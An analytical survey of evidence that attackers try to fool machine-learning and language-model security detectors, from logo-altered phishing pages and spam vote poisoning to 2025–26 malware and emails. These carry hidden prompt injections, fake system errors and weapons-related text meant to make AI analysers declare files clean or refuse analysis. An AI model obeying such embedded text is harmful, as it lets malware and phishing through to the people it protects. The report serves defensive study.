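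The misses in which the logo looked genuine are more relevant, because a logo might still look genuine after a calculated change. In 206 of the Phishpedia cases, the model found the right part of the page but failed to match the logo. The threshold for a match was a similarity of 0.83, and 190 of the 206 logos scored between 0.6 and 0.83. Ji and colleagues write that such results "could indicate potential adversarial manipulation".

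The scores only weakly support that idea. Every logo that fails to match scores below the threshold by definition, and one that closely resembles the original will usually score not far below it, so the same pattern would appear without any manipulation. An unusual cluster of logos just under 0.83, with few just above it, would be more suspicious. The phishers would also have needed a reason to tune their logos to these research models, because the products protecting their victims may have used quite different ones.

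A laboratory test in the same paper helps explain why crude changes are so common in real attacks. The researchers altered the logos of 110 brands and paired the pages with lookalike web addresses. Phishpedia detected 68 percent of the pages with unaltered logos. Its detection rate fell to 11 percent when the logo was missing, 18 percent when the colours were different and 32 percent when the logo was blurred. Three standard gradient-based attacks lowered the rate only to between 58 and 61 percent. The comparison is uneven because the gradient-based changes had to be hard for a person to notice. But phishers do not have to work within that limit, and anyone with an image editor can delete or recolour a logo.

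### What each search could have found

The three studies have different blind spots.

| Study | Inputs | Evasion it could find | Evasion it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apruzzese and colleagues | Pages that one vendor's detector was unsure about | Partial successes against a deployed product | Pages that the detector confidently allowed |
| Yuan and colleagues | Public images on two Chinese platforms | Images that fooled at least one of four detectors | Images altered heavily enough to defeat the search tool too |
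| Ji and colleagues | Phishing pages that someone had reported | Confident misses by research models | Pages that nobody reported, or that vanished before the crawler arrived |

None of them combines a deployed security product with independent knowledge of which inputs were malicious. A vendor could do this by looking up the scores its detector originally gave to pages that victims or banks later reported as phishing. This would reveal the phishing pages that the detector had confidently rated as benign, and analysts could check those pages for the tactics in the 2022 log.

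All three studies also examined images, in which a reviewer can see what has changed and guess why. This is harder with malware, because a few hundred bytes added to a program to lower a classifier's score look much the same as bytes left over from a packer.

### Guessed or calculated?

Apruzzese and colleagues concede that even with images, a calculated change is extremely hard to tell from an educated guess. A program could try a hundred levels of blur on a logo and keep the one with the lowest score, and a reviewer would put the result down to guesswork. A reviewer could also make the opposite mistake, because speckled noise from an ordinary image editor can resemble the output of a gradient-based attack.

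This uncertainty limits what a search can conclude from finding no calculated examples. Let q be the share of evasive pages that attackers calculated, and r the chance that a reviewer would recognise such a page. If the pages are independent of one another, the chance of recognising none in a sample of 100 is:

(1 − qr)¹⁰⁰

That chance drops to about 5 percent when qr is 3 percent. Finding none in 100 therefore suggests that q is below about 3 percent if reviewers recognise every calculated page, but q could be as high as 30 percent if they recognise only one in ten. These limits apply only to the kind of page in the sample, so they don't cover the confident misses. Pages made by the same phisher are also not independent, which loosens the limits further.

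Nobody has measured r for the phishing log. *Stealthy Porn* comes closest, but it used its 200 test images to check whether the search tool would retrieve a calculated image, not whether a person looking at the image would know what it was.

Apruzzese and colleagues suggest that digital forensics might eventually help. Ji and colleagues recommend rescaling images or removing noise from them before a model processes them, and this defence could also serve as a test. Such cleaning can weaken faint, calculated changes, but it does not restore a cropped or deleted logo. If the detector recognised a brand only after cleaning, faint noise would be a likely cause of the original failure. The test would not detect an attack in which a program had only chosen the best degree of blur.

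Apruzzese and colleagues published screenshots of the 100 pages, so anyone can check how they labelled the tactics. The detector that had difficulty with those pages is proprietary, so only its vendor could run the cleaning test on it.

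## Which criminal campaigns have vendors said were aimed at machine learning?

Security vendors and researchers have described several ransomware, banking malware and spam campaigns as attempts to mislead machine-learning detectors. They usually documented what they saw quite well, but they nearly always inferred the attackers' motive, and in several cases a simpler motive fits the same facts.

### Cerber's new packaging

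Cerber was a family of ransomware that spread by email. In March 2017 the security company Trend Micro described variants with a new delivery method. The email linked to a self-extracting archive in a Dropbox account that the attackers controlled. The archive contained a script, a small program library and a data file. The script started the library, which decrypted part of the data file and ran the result, a loader that injected Cerber into an ordinary Windows process.

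Earlier versions of Cerber could already inject themselves into other processes without a separate loader. Trend Micro said the criminals added one to evade static machine learning models, which judge a file without running it. Self-extracting archives look much alike whatever they contain, and a short, unencrypted library has few features that a model would flag as suspicious.

That explanation of how a static model might fail is sound, but it is weaker evidence of what the criminals intended, because splitting the malware also hinders scanners that contain no model. A signature scanner that checks each file separately would find no Cerber code in the library and only scrambled data in the file beside it. A sandbox that received only the library would have nothing harmful to run.

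The loader also stopped if it found a virtual machine, a sandbox, certain analysis tools or products from six security vendors, including Trend Micro. Evading a learned detector on a computer with one of those vendors' products would not have helped the criminals, because the loader would have stopped anyway. If they were targeting a model, it probably belonged to a vendor outside those six.

Microsoft saw Cerber in different packaging that month and gave a more ordinary explanation. *Ransomware operators are hiding malware deeper in installer packages* (Lelli, 2017) described a wave of installers that delivered Cerber, Locky and other ransomware. The criminals had removed the library that used to decrypt the malware and added harmless plug-ins, a background image and an uninstaller, an approach SecurityWeek summed up as trying to look as normal as possible. SC Magazine's *Malicious NSIS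 installers used to disperse ransomware evolve and grow in number* reported that more than 1,100 different installers of this kind appeared each day at the peak, in late February and early March.

Lelli attributed all this to a wish to evade antivirus software in general. Together, the two accounts suggest that distributors kept changing the packaging and used whatever got past detection. One package used a plain library and the other had dropped its library, so it is hard to see either as tailored to a model.

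Trend Micro wrote that the packaging "could be said to be designed" to evade machine learning, but it published no comparison of how a model scored the old and new packaging. The article recommended products that were "not overly reliant on machine learning" and listed the company's own layered products. Trend Micro's later *Ransomware Recap* dropped the "could be said" and referred to Cerber's evolution "to evade machine learning" as something already found.

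The same roundup described a newer Cerber feature that used the Windows firewall to stop installed security products from sending data out. That would cut a product off from its cloud models, but it would also interfere with signature updates, so this feature too would be useful against a product that doesn't use machine learning.

### News stories inside TrickBot and Emotet

In January 2020 the news site BleepingComputer reported that samples of TrickBot, a banking trojan, contained text from articles about President Trump's impeachment. Trend Micro's *Trickbot, Emotet Use Text About Trump to Evade Detection* (2020) describes one sample in which snippets from a story in *The Independent* filled the fields that hold a program's internal name, description and original filename, and another that carried text from CNN in added metadata tags. Trend Micro's researchers then found samples of Emotet,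 a related trojan that often delivered TrickBot, with text from an article about an interview Trump had given just before that year's Super Bowl.

Spadafora reported in *Malware strains using coronavirus to avoid detection* that by March the text in both trojans had changed to sentences from CNN's coverage of the pandemic.

The claim about machine learning came from Vitali Kremez, then head of the security research group SentinelLabs. He argued that the text served as "goodware" strings, which make a file resemble legitimate software, and that it might get malware past the machine-learning engines of certain antivirus products. He cited the Cylance bypass as proof that the method could work. Skylight Cyber had published that bypass in July 2019, about six months before the TrickBot report, so criminals had time to read it.

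This technique only partly resembles the Cylance bypass, in which Skylight's researchers used a large volume of text from a computer game that the product trusted. News stories have no such connection to trusted software. The name and description fields of a legitimate program normally contain a product name, so a model might well flag a sentence about impeachment in those fields as unusual.

The practice of adding harmless text to malware was also older than the bypass. The malware's developers used a crypter, a tool or service that repackages malware so that scanners no longer recognise it. BleepingComputer described adding text from books or news articles as a common technique among crypters, whose makers hoped that security software would have whitelisted the text. New text also changes the file, which breaks any signature that included the old text.

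Random characters would break a signature just as well, though, so whoever chose real prose probably wanted the file to look ordinary to software that scores its contents. That software could be a learned model or hand-written rules. Kremez's reading is therefore plausible, but it concerns the crypter's operators, and the gangs behind TrickBot and Emotet may have known nothing about the text.

Spadafora wrote that nobody yet knew if the strings helped the criminals, and SC Magazine's *Coronavirus news being used to sneak malware past AV programs* also described the tactic's overall efficiency as unknown. A vendor could have tested this on its own product by scoring the same sample with and without the strings.

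### Clean features in malware and spam

Microsoft had made a much broader claim in July 2019, writing that attackers "routinely" try to mislead models by padding malware with features that the models associate with legitimate files. In late 2018 it had begun to counter this by deploying monotonic models, in which adding a feature to a file can never lower its malware score.

A simple version works as follows. Let xᵢ be 1 if a file has feature i and 0 if it does not, and let wᵢ be the weight the model has learned for that feature:

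f(x) = σ(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

Here b is a constant and σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. In an ordinary model some weights are negative, because some features are more common in harmless files. In an invented example, a malicious file's total inside the brackets is 3, which gives a score of 0.95. If an attacker adds clean features with a combined weight of −2, the score falls to 0.73, and a product with a threshold of 0.90 lets the file run. A monotonic model has no negative weights, so the attacker would have to remove malicious features instead, which is harder without breaking the malware.

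Monotonic models catch less malware overall because they do not use evidence that a file is harmless. Microsoft therefore ran them alongside its ordinary models. It reported that one monotonic model protected an average of 200,000 devices a month from malware that nothing else had blocked.

This is the largest figure any vendor has attached to such a claim. It is good evidence that the ordinary models were missing a lot of malware, but much weaker evidence that criminals were deliberately evading them. A file can have clean features for reasons unrelated to detection, for example because the criminal hid the malware inside a copy of a genuine program. A new model may also catch malware the old ones missed because it works differently.

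Most of Microsoft's examples of malware in use involve code-signing certificates, which vouch for a program's publisher. The criminals behind several malware families posed as legitimate businesses to obtain certificates, and LockerGoga, ransomware used against industrial firms in early 2019, also carried a trusted signature. A model may count a valid certificate in a file's favour, but criminals would want certificates even if no security product used machine learning, because Windows, company rules on which programs may run, and cautious users also favour signed files.

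Spam offers a clearer example of content meant only for software. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), an overview by a Google researcher, described a spammer who used a quirk in the way Gmail displayed attachments to include a section that recipients never saw, filled with the names of reputable websites. Since recipients could not see this text, it can only have been meant for a filter. But Gmail's filter combined two learned classifiers with a reputation system and other techniques, and the names might have helped against any of them. Bursztein described the trick as an attempt and did not report whether it succeeded.

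### False votes on spam

Spammers have also targeted the data that filters learn from. Email services ask users to correct the filter by marking messages as "spam" or "not spam", and anyone with an account can do this. Bursztein wrote that Google regularly saw some of the most advanced spammer groups report huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam". Google counted at least four large-scale attempts to shift the Gmail filter this way between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

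Intent is clearer here than in any of the malware cases. Someone who repackages a file or pads it with text might have several aims, but spammers who file mass false reports on their own spam can only be trying to change how the filter treats it. Bursztein also named the product and described the target as Google's classifier. His account leaves out the number of reports, how Google connected them to spammer groups, and whether the filter let more spam through as a result.

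The practice was at least seven years old by then. Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011), in *Spam or ham?*, studied four months of votes at a large webmail provider, where spammers used bots to make hijacked accounts vote "not spam" on incoming spam. The researchers grouped accounts that behaved alike and identified 1.1 million as potentially compromised, with a false positive rate of 0.17 percent. At that rate, a provider with 100 million innocent accounts would wrongly flag 170,000 of them.

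According to Ramachandran and colleagues, the votes caused spam to be labelled as legitimate, so the spammers' internet addresses stayed in use for longer. False votes would work just as well against a filter that had no learned model and merely counted votes for and against each sender.

Bursztein recommends three defences:

- Limit how much any one user or internet address can contribute to the training data.
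- Compare each newly trained model with its predecessor on the same traffic before switching over.
- Keep a fixed set of known attacks and normal messages that every new model must classify correctly before release.

If Google followed its own researcher's advice, the four attempts may have had no effect. But the number of accounts in the 2011 study shows the limits of the first defence, which allows each account only one vote. Suppose a filter trusts a sender once half of the votes on its mail are "not spam", and real users have cast 300 votes for "spam" and 20 for "not spam". A spammer would then need 280 more "not spam" votes from 280 accounts, which someone who controls a million accounts could easily supply.

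Researchers had predicted a different attack, making a spam filter block legitimate mail. When the 2008 work on this attack appeared, Mason (2008) remarked in *interesting paper*, a message to the mailing list of the spam filter SpamBayes, that he hadn't seen spammers use attacks of that kind. This is compatible with the later reports, because a spammer earns nothing from blocking other people's mail. False "not spam" votes help the spammer's own messages arrive, and they require no knowledge of how the filter works.

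### The ransomware variants on VirusTotal

The evidence of intent is much weaker in the 2020 VirusTotal case. MITRE's original entry, added to the catalogue that December (keithmanville, 2020, *added VirusTotal case-study*), lists Christiaan Beek of McAfee as the person who reported the case. McAfee's researchers had noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family and traced it to many samples uploaded within a short time.

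The samples contained equivalent text, and their code was between 74 and 98 percent similar. All had the same compile time, a timestamp that records when source code was turned into a finished program. Rebuilding the ransomware for each version would normally change that timestamp, so the match suggests that someone repeatedly ran one finished file through the code-altering tool that the researchers identified.

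These details show how someone made the files. MITRE goes further and calls the case poisoning because several vendors labeled the files as ransomware.

Those labels were arguably correct, because the files were damaged copies of the ransomware and a vendor might reasonably want its product to block them. Poisoning requires a later change in how a model treats other files, and MITRE describes no such change. A ransomware gang would also have no obvious reason to do this. Training a detector to label many variations of a file as ransomware should make the family easier to recognise, unless the damaged copies resembled harmless software and caused false alarms.

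Someone merely trying out the tool would have left the same evidence. The agreement among "several vendors" may also be weaker evidence than it appears, because vendors have copied each other's verdicts in the past.

### Doctored files and the Kaspersky allegation

The copying was the background to a bitter dispute in the antivirus industry. In 2010 the Russian company Kaspersky Lab described an experiment in which it created ten harmless files and told VirusTotal that it considered them malicious. Within a week and a half, as many as 14 other companies were calling the files dangerous. The chief executive of Dr.Web, a Russian competitor, told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that both firms had experimented with ways to expose rivals that blindly accepted shared verdicts.

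In the Reuters story *Russian antivirus firm faked malware to harm rivals*, Menn (2015) quoted two anonymous former Kaspersky employees. They alleged that the company had tricked competitors' products into treating clean files as malicious for more than ten years, with a peak between 2009 and 2013. Kaspersky strongly denied it.

According to allegations reported by Reuters, engineers took an important file found on many computers, inserted malicious code and submitted the result anonymously to VirusTotal. Other vendors' systems correctly flagged the altered file. If it was similar enough to the original, their products would then flag the clean version too. This kind of poisoning makes a detector block too much, which is the opposite of what the Gmail attempts were meant to do.

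In March 2013, Microsoft customers complained that its antivirus program had quarantined a piece of printer software. Dennis Batchelder, who directed Microsoft's antimalware research, found after about six hours that an unknown attacker had added malicious code to a copy of the legitimate file. Over the following months, his team found thousands of other legitimate files that someone had altered to look malicious. AVG, another antivirus company, had received waves of damaged samples about four times a year for roughly four years, the last of them in early 2013.

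Nobody has established who was responsible. Batchelder told his staff not to try, and Reuters had no evidence connecting Kaspersky to the printer case. Kaspersky Lab (2015) replied that it had also been a victim in 2012, when an unknown source uploaded bad files to VirusTotal. It added that leading vendors had met privately in Berlin in October 2013 to discuss the attacks. An executive at Avast, which had found doctored network drivers, suspected that skilled malware writers were having fun at the industry's expense.

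It is also unclear whether the attacks misled learned models. Batchelder said the weakness was that vendors' systems relied on what others sent them. A product that used simple similarity rules to compare new files with known malware could have made the same mistake. Still, the method would suit an attack on any detector that learns from shared samples. Criminals could benefit from such an attack because a vendor embarrassed by false alarms may raise its threshold for blocking, which lets more malware through.

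### Intent and effect

On the four questions used earlier to grade cases, the claims come out as follows.

| Case | Who acted? | Learned part of a deployed product? | Sign of intent | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cerber packaging (2017) | Criminals | No particular product | Weak: the packaging would hinder many kinds of scanner | No test published |
| News text in TrickBot and Emotet (2020) | Criminals, probably a crypter's operators | No particular product | Moderate: real prose with no function in the program | Unknown |
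| Malware with clean features (2019) | Various malware gangs | Yes, Microsoft's cloud models | Weak: certificates have other uses | Some models missed the malware; a monotonic model blocked it |
| Hidden domains in spam (before 2018) | A spammer | Partly: Gmail's filter also had other components | Strong that the target was a filter, weaker that it was a model | Not reported |
| False votes at a webmail provider (2011) | Spammers | Unclear | Strong | The filter mislabelled spam as legitimate |
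| False reports to Gmail (2017–18) | Spammers | Yes | Strong | Not reported |
| Ransomware variants on VirusTotal (2020) | Unknown | Indirectly, through shared samples | Weak | Vendors labelled the files; no known change in a model |
| Doctored clean files (2012–13) | Unknown | Unclear | Strong | Products quarantined customers' clean files |

The doctored files show both intent and effect, since thousands of altered files cannot be an accident and customers lost the use of working software. But no one has shown that criminals made the files or that a learned model made the mistake. Among the cases with a criminal actor, the false votes of 2011 come closest to showing both intent and effect. However, the spammers would have benefited from false votes in any filter that counted votes, so the case does not show that the effect depended on machine learning.

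The evidence on the Gmail attempts has the opposite gap. The attackers were known criminals, the detector used machine learning and the purpose was clear, but no result was reported. Google could have filled this gap by publishing how much spam reached users' inboxes before, during and after the four attempts.

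## Have attackers begun to target detectors built on large language models?

Since about January 2025, people who write malware and phishing emails have been adding text that is useful only if a language model reads it. Some are criminals, some belong to groups aligned with North Korea or Russia, and some are unidentified. Researchers have documented the attempts in detail, but they have not shown in any of the main published cases that the text got an attack past a named security product.

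### How language models came to read malware

Much malware analysis consists of reverse engineering, or working out what a program does from its machine code. The work is slow and repetitive, so analysts took an early interest in language models. According to Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025), they began with specialised add-ons and moved on to programs that could explain code in seconds. By 2025 some were using general models such as OpenAI's o3 to help with investigations as they progressed.

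The models connect to analysis tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking models to other software. Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, has described how to use it to link models to IDA Pro and Ghidra, two tools that turn machine code into something a person can read. Check Point noted that some set-ups let the model run commands on a computer.

Language models also check code before anyone installs it. Programmers build software from ready-made packages that they download from public registries, such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. Criminals upload malicious packages to the same registries. StepSecurity (2026), a company that protects software build systems, writes that security firms increasingly use language models to inspect and summarise suspicious packages.

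Email filters have since begun to use language models too. Sublime Security, an email security company, has an AI agent that examines messages and gives reasons for classifying them as malicious. IT Brew cites a 2026 report by Mimecast, another email security company, in which 55 percent of surveyed organisations said they used AI to detect threats, up from 46 percent a year earlier. That figure covers AI in general, so the share using language models must be lower.

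Some of these tools decide what to block, while others only write a summary for a human analyst. Misleading the second kind may waste an analyst's time or produce a false report without letting any malware through.

### Why text inside a sample can steer a model

Fetterman (2026), in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, a survey for Cisco Talos, describes a pipeline that extracts text from a suspicious file and submits it to a language model. In simplified form, the model receives:

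instructions + analyst's question + text from the file

The attacker controls the last part. If that part contains a sentence that looks like an instruction, a model that does not strictly separate the parts may follow it. ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026) describes this as a weakness in the architecture of today's language models, which have no dependable boundary between trusted instructions and untrusted content.

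An attack on a detector built on a language model is much easier to attempt than one on an ordinary classifier, where the attacker has to alter the right features without breaking the malware. An attacker who expects a language model can write a request in plain English and put it in a code comment, which the computer skips, so the malware runs exactly as before.

The motive is easier to establish from a comment addressed to an AI tool than from repacking, because the comment would be pointless if no model were reading the file. Most of these cases are therefore clear examples of ML-specific evasion, at least in intent.

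Attackers have tried to make the model either report that a file is safe or refuse or abandon the analysis. For the first aim, they write that the file is safe or instruct the model to report that it is. For the second, they can include a request that AI companies train their models to decline, such as a request for help with weapons. They can also use false error messages to make it appear that the model's own tools have failed.

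A refusal helps the attacker only if the pipeline handles it badly, for example by treating a missing answer as a clean result and letting the malware through. Sending the file to a human analyst would work against the attacker, because a harmless software package has no reason to contain a question about nuclear weapons.

### Early attempts in code

Fetterman considers FRUITSHELL the first malware of this type. It is a short script from January 2025 that lets an attacker run commands on someone else's computer. A two-line comment at the top, addressed to AI tools, describes the script as a harmless program that only generates prime numbers, although it contains no code to do so. Google's threat researchers later reported FRUITSHELL in active use.

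Over the 15 months after someone first uploaded the script to VirusTotal, Talos found the same comment, word for word, in nine other scripts by at least four actors. None of the nine was a variant of FRUITSHELL, so the actors had copied only the comment. They may have found it in a public code repository, since Fetterman links to a copy of the original script in one. That they copied it is weak evidence that it works, because pasting two lines takes seconds and an attacker can rarely see how a victim's AI tool responded.

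Skynet, which ATLAS lists as an incident, was the first case to become widely known. An anonymous user in the Netherlands uploaded the file to VirusTotal in early June 2025, and Check Point published its analysis on 25 June. The file contained text telling a model to forget its earlier instructions and report that it had found no malware.

Check Point tried the file on two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1. Both ignored the text and continued their analysis. The test was small, and o3 was among the strongest models of its time, so a cheaper model inside a scanner might have behaved differently. Dark Reading's *And Now Malware That Tells AI to Ignore It?* (2025) reported that one of the two models was Check Point's own, but Check Point's account names only OpenAI models.

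Check Point speculated that the author's motives might include practical interest, curiosity or a wish to make a statement. One of its managers told The Stack that the work was well below the level of state hackers. Skynet was unfinished and nobody has connected it to a victim, so it shows only that someone had the idea and tried it.

In December 2025 The Hacker News (2025) reported that real users had installed a malicious npm package, eslint-plugin-unicorn-ts-2, which posed as an add-on for ESLint, a popular tool for checking JavaScript code. The package stole environment variables, settings that often include passwords and access keys. Koi Security found a sentence in version 1.2.1 telling the reader to forget what it knew and accept that the code was legitimate. The program stored the sentence but never used it.

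The package's 18,988 downloads don't show that the sentence worked, because npm had left the package online even after the Open Source Security Foundation's scanner identified an earlier version as malicious on 20 February 2024. Vulnerability databases never listed version 1.2.1, which Koi attributed to their failure to follow up the original finding. Koi's AI-based scanner caught the sentence, and the company said it did not know whether any other tool had been fooled. Koi gave no date for version 1.2.1, so the sentence could be older or newer than Skynet's.

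ESET describes a cruder attempt in another npm package, whose main file repeated a stock chatbot phrase tens of thousands of times before the malicious script began. The package's author apparently hoped to fill the model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can process at once, before it reached the script. Cisco Talos lists limited context as a common difficulty with models that analysts run on their own machines, so this method may work best against small local models. It would be less useful against a scanner that reads a long file in pieces.

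### Phishing emails with text for the filter

Reports of similar text in phishing emails began in August 2025. The researcher Anurag analysed a message, dated 20 August, that warned Gmail users their password was about to expire. According to Cyber Security News' *New Gmail Phishing Attack Uses AI Prompt Injection to Evade Detection* (2025), the message contained hidden prompts intended to confuse automated analysis. Apostol (2025), in *Gmail Hidden Prompts Suggest Attackers Attempt AI Prompt Injection*, more cautiously described the prompts as "possible".

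An email sent on 6 September had a clearer purpose. It claimed to contain an invoice from Booking.com, and it included hidden text instructing a language model to classify the message as benign and repeat a low risk rating. StrongestLayer, the email security company that found it, also found text meant for language models in a file that the attack downloaded later. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* (2025) says the attack used these instructions "to bypass AI-driven security scanners". The article does not name a scanner that the email got past, so the phrase is better read as describing the aim.

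The attackers were otherwise not especially sophisticated. Their attachment exploited a Windows flaw that Microsoft patched in 2022, so it could infect only computers that had gone years without an update.

#### Newsletters and romance novels

The most common emails that Sublime Security sees contain no instructions. Bertiger and Wescott, who work for the company, described two examples in May 2026. One was a fake cloud storage warning with text from a genuine Adidas newsletter hidden below it in zero-size font. The other imitated a health insurance message and contained part of a romance novel in almost the same colour as the background.

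Sublime's system caught both. Wescott told IT Brew that he had first seen the tactic about three months earlier and had counted a few dozen unique cases in the week of the interview. "We did not see it work," he said.

Bertiger and Wescott call this "indirect prompt injection", but the text gives the model misleading evidence, much as the news stories inside TrickBot did, and contains no instruction to abandon its task. Spammers were adding ordinary prose to their messages long before email filters used language models, and it could also mislead an older statistical filter. Sublime's own AI agent described the romance novel as an attempt to evade spam filters. These emails are therefore good evidence that phishers are trying to influence automated filters, but weak evidence that they are targeting language models in particular.

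Counting hidden newsletters as attacks on language models produces a much higher total than counting only instructions. Bertiger and Wescott write that less than 1 percent of the prompt injection they see takes the blunt form familiar from news stories, in which the text tells a model to ignore its instructions.

#### Text posing as browser data

Scholten and Filar (2026), in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*, describe a phishing campaign that Sublime considered closer to the blunt form. The example they published invited its recipient to open a shared document before a deadline on 14 May 2026. A passage below the invitation, after a large blank space, looked like data about someone's open browser tabs. Part of it was in the first person, as if by an AI assistant explaining how it uses such data and why it ignores commands embedded in it.

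Scholten and Filar believe the phisher wanted a model to mistake this passage for its own reasoning and overlook the phishing link. They also suggest that the false browser data may have had more ordinary uses, such as tracking the messages or passing information to the phishing page.

The passage might even have been included by accident. It begins with a remark about HTML styling for old editors, which reads like part of a request to an AI assistant. A phisher who used a browser's built-in assistant to write the email could have copied some of the assistant's background instructions along with the text. Sublime's AI agent flagged the messages as malicious in any case, partly because the link redirected from a Google address to a malicious site.

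Other specialists also see these attacks as more experimental than established. Steve Wilson told ReversingLabs that people in underground communities were discussing and selling tools for hiding prompts in content that AI systems read, but he had seen no evidence that hiding prompts had become a routine, large-scale technique in email attacks.

### False errors and forbidden topics in 2026

The malware reported in 2026 relied more on stopping the analysis. On 22 May someone uploaded a program for Apple computers to VirusTotal. The program steals browser data and saved passwords and gives its operator remote control. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes a block of text inside it with 38 false system messages, such as warnings that the session has expired, that the computer has run out of memory or disk space, and that operations keep failing.

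The text also imitates the markers that an AI analysis tool might use to separate its instructions from the contents of a file. If a model treats the messages as real output from its tools, it may shorten or abandon its analysis. This trick could be harder to defend against than a direct command, because a model should stop when its tools really fail.

SentinelLABS attributes Gaslight with high confidence to a group of North Korea-aligned malware. Its evidence is that Apple's built-in malware scanner detects the program under a family of rules that SentinelLABS associates with North Korean activity. The report does not identify a victim or describe a test of the false messages on any model.

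A month after the upload, none of VirusTotal's static engines detected the program. The false messages probably contributed little to this, because they can only affect tools that pass them to a language model.

#### Hades

In early June, malware called Hades spread through Python packages on PyPI. It steals passwords and access keys from software developers, then uses them to publish infected versions of other packages. According to SC Media, the security company Socket found 37 malicious files in 19 packages in the first wave, which The Hacker News (2026) also covered. Socket's *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers* added 23 more. By then, the broader campaign, including related malware on npm, had produced 471 malicious package versions.

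The main Hades file began with a long comment intended for language models. Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026) described it as text about nuclear and biological weapons. Socket thought it was meant to trigger a model's safety rules, so that the model would refuse to continue before reaching the malware. StepSecurity, however, reported that the comment contained instructions for models to ignore the code below it and declare the package clean.

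Both companies examined some of the same packages, and Socket mentions false system instructions as well as forbidden topics, so the comment was probably meant both to make a model refuse to answer and to make it declare the package clean. A single model cannot do both, so the attacker may have wanted to cover several kinds of model, some more likely to refuse and others more likely to obey.

Neither company published a test of the comment. Socket's AI scanner correctly described one malicious package from the second wave, but that package lacked the file with the comment. Socket called the comment "not a magical bypass" and wrote that it could disrupt poorly designed scanners that rely on a language model first, while ordinary detection rules would still work.

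According to Socket, Hades also interfered with StepSecurity's monitoring tool in a more conventional way, by blocking the internet addresses the tool uses to communicate. Such blocking would work whether or not the tool used a language model.

It is unclear who ran the campaign. The scale of the credential theft suggests criminals, and SC Media notes that Hades follows the pattern of Mini Shai-Hulud, earlier malware from a group called TeamPCP. But SentinelLABS mentions that Shai-Hulud code had leaked, so someone else could have reused it. The leaked code contained a special string intended to stop Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, from analysing it. It is unusual for malware to target a named AI tool, although Claude Code is not primarily a security product.

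#### GuardBreaker

ESET found a simpler version of the refusal trick in a script used against a target in Ukraine. A comment in the script contained a request for help building a nuclear weapon. The script installed MATCHBOIL, a program that delivers further malware and is used only by the Russia-aligned group UAC-0099. ESET named the technique GuardBreaker and described it publicly in late August and September 2026, after Ukraine's computer emergency response team documented the wider attack in July.

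Markovic (2026), in *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware*, reports that UAC-0099 usually targets transport and energy organisations. UAC-0099 has previously handed targets to Sandworm, a hacking group linked to Russian military intelligence. The technique has therefore been used in a serious espionage operation, whereas the earlier Skynet sample was unfinished.

ESET took the comment as a sign that the group expected its target to use AI for defence. The group checked for conventional analysis tools in other recent attacks, so it clearly thinks about who might examine its malware. But the comment took almost no effort to add, and the group could have included it without knowing anything about the target's software. ESET's articles do not report whether the comment stopped any scanner.

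### What Cisco Talos counted and tested

*Introducing CAIRN* (Fetterman, 2026) presents a toolkit for finding and classifying malware that uses AI. One of its categories, "AI-Analysis Evasion", covers malware containing natural-language instructions meant to influence automated analysis. Fetterman's October survey of this category includes 84 distinct samples, collected between January 2025 and July 2026, from four families: FRUITSHELL, PLOTSAFE, HOLLOWCLAD and MANTLEMAZE.

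The total of 84 is a count of files, and one author can easily produce dozens of variants. Security companies often give the same malware different names, so the files can't be treated as additional to the cases above. The total also can't be used to estimate how common the technique is among malware in general, because CAIRN searches specifically for this kind of language.

Its most useful result is that the best techniques steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35 percent of test runs. This is much better for attackers than Skynet's failure on two models, and it shows that the threat to an unprotected language model is real. But the average technique must have done worse, and steering a model in a test is different from getting through a product with other layers of defence.

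Adding the text also carries a risk for the attacker. Fetterman points out that it has to be readable, so a defender can search for it. Let m be the chance that a model misses the malware without the added text, s the chance that it misses the malware with the text, and d the chance that a separate search finds the text and blocks the file. Considering only these two checks, the text is worth adding if:

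(1 − d) × s > m

Suppose s is 0.35, treating every successful run in the Talos tests as a miss, and m is 0.10, an invented figure. The text then helps the attacker only if the search catches less than about 71 percent of such files (d below 0.71).

Fetterman goes further and calls the technique "always detectable", which is too strong. Software can always find text that a model can read, but it may not recognise what the text is for. An extract from a novel, for example, lacks the obvious search terms found in a comment that addresses AI tools directly. A search for suspicious phrases would also flag legitimate files, such as programs that test AI systems for this weakness.

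Another simple defence would be to delete comments before the model reads the code. This would have removed the added text from FRUITSHELL, Hades and GuardBreaker, but not from Skynet, Gaslight and the ESLint package, where the text was part of the program itself. Fetterman and SentinelLABS both recommend the more general approach of building analysis tools that never treat a file's contents as instructions.

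### Attempts and demonstrated bypasses

The published cases differ a good deal in who was behind them and in whether anyone tested the text.

| Case | Actor | Aim | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skynet (June 2025) | Unknown | Benign verdict | Failed on two OpenAI models |
| Booking.com email (September 2025) | Criminals | Benign verdict | No test described |
| ESLint package (reported December 2025) | Criminals | Benign verdict | Koi's scanner caught it; effect on others unknown |
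| Hidden newsletters and fiction (2026) | Criminals | Benign verdict | Sublime caught both published examples |
| False browser data (May 2026) | Criminals | Unclear, probably a benign verdict | Sublime's AI agent flagged it |
| macOS.Gaslight (May 2026) | North Korea-aligned | Abandoned analysis | No test described |
| Hades (June 2026) | Probably criminals | Refusal and benign verdict | No test described |
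| GuardBreaker (reported August 2026) | Russia-aligned group | Refusal | No test described |
| Talos's four families (2025–26) | Several | Influence on AI analysis | Best techniques worked in about 35% of test runs |

Both state-aligned groups tried to stop the analysis, while most of the criminals wanted a benign verdict. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but the attackers' different goals could explain the difference. A phisher needs a filter to deliver the email within seconds, and a refusal by the model might leave it in quarantine. A spy already inside a network benefits from each day that analysts fail to understand the malware, even if they know it is there.

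We know how a working security product handled a real attack only from the Sublime cases and the ESLint package. The product caught the attack each time, but these results are less reassuring than they seem because the companies were reporting their own products' successes. The clearest evidence that the technique can work comes from the Talos tests, which are demonstrations by researchers. The sources support the claim that criminals and state-aligned groups are attempting ML-specific evasion, but they do not document a real attack in which it succeeded.

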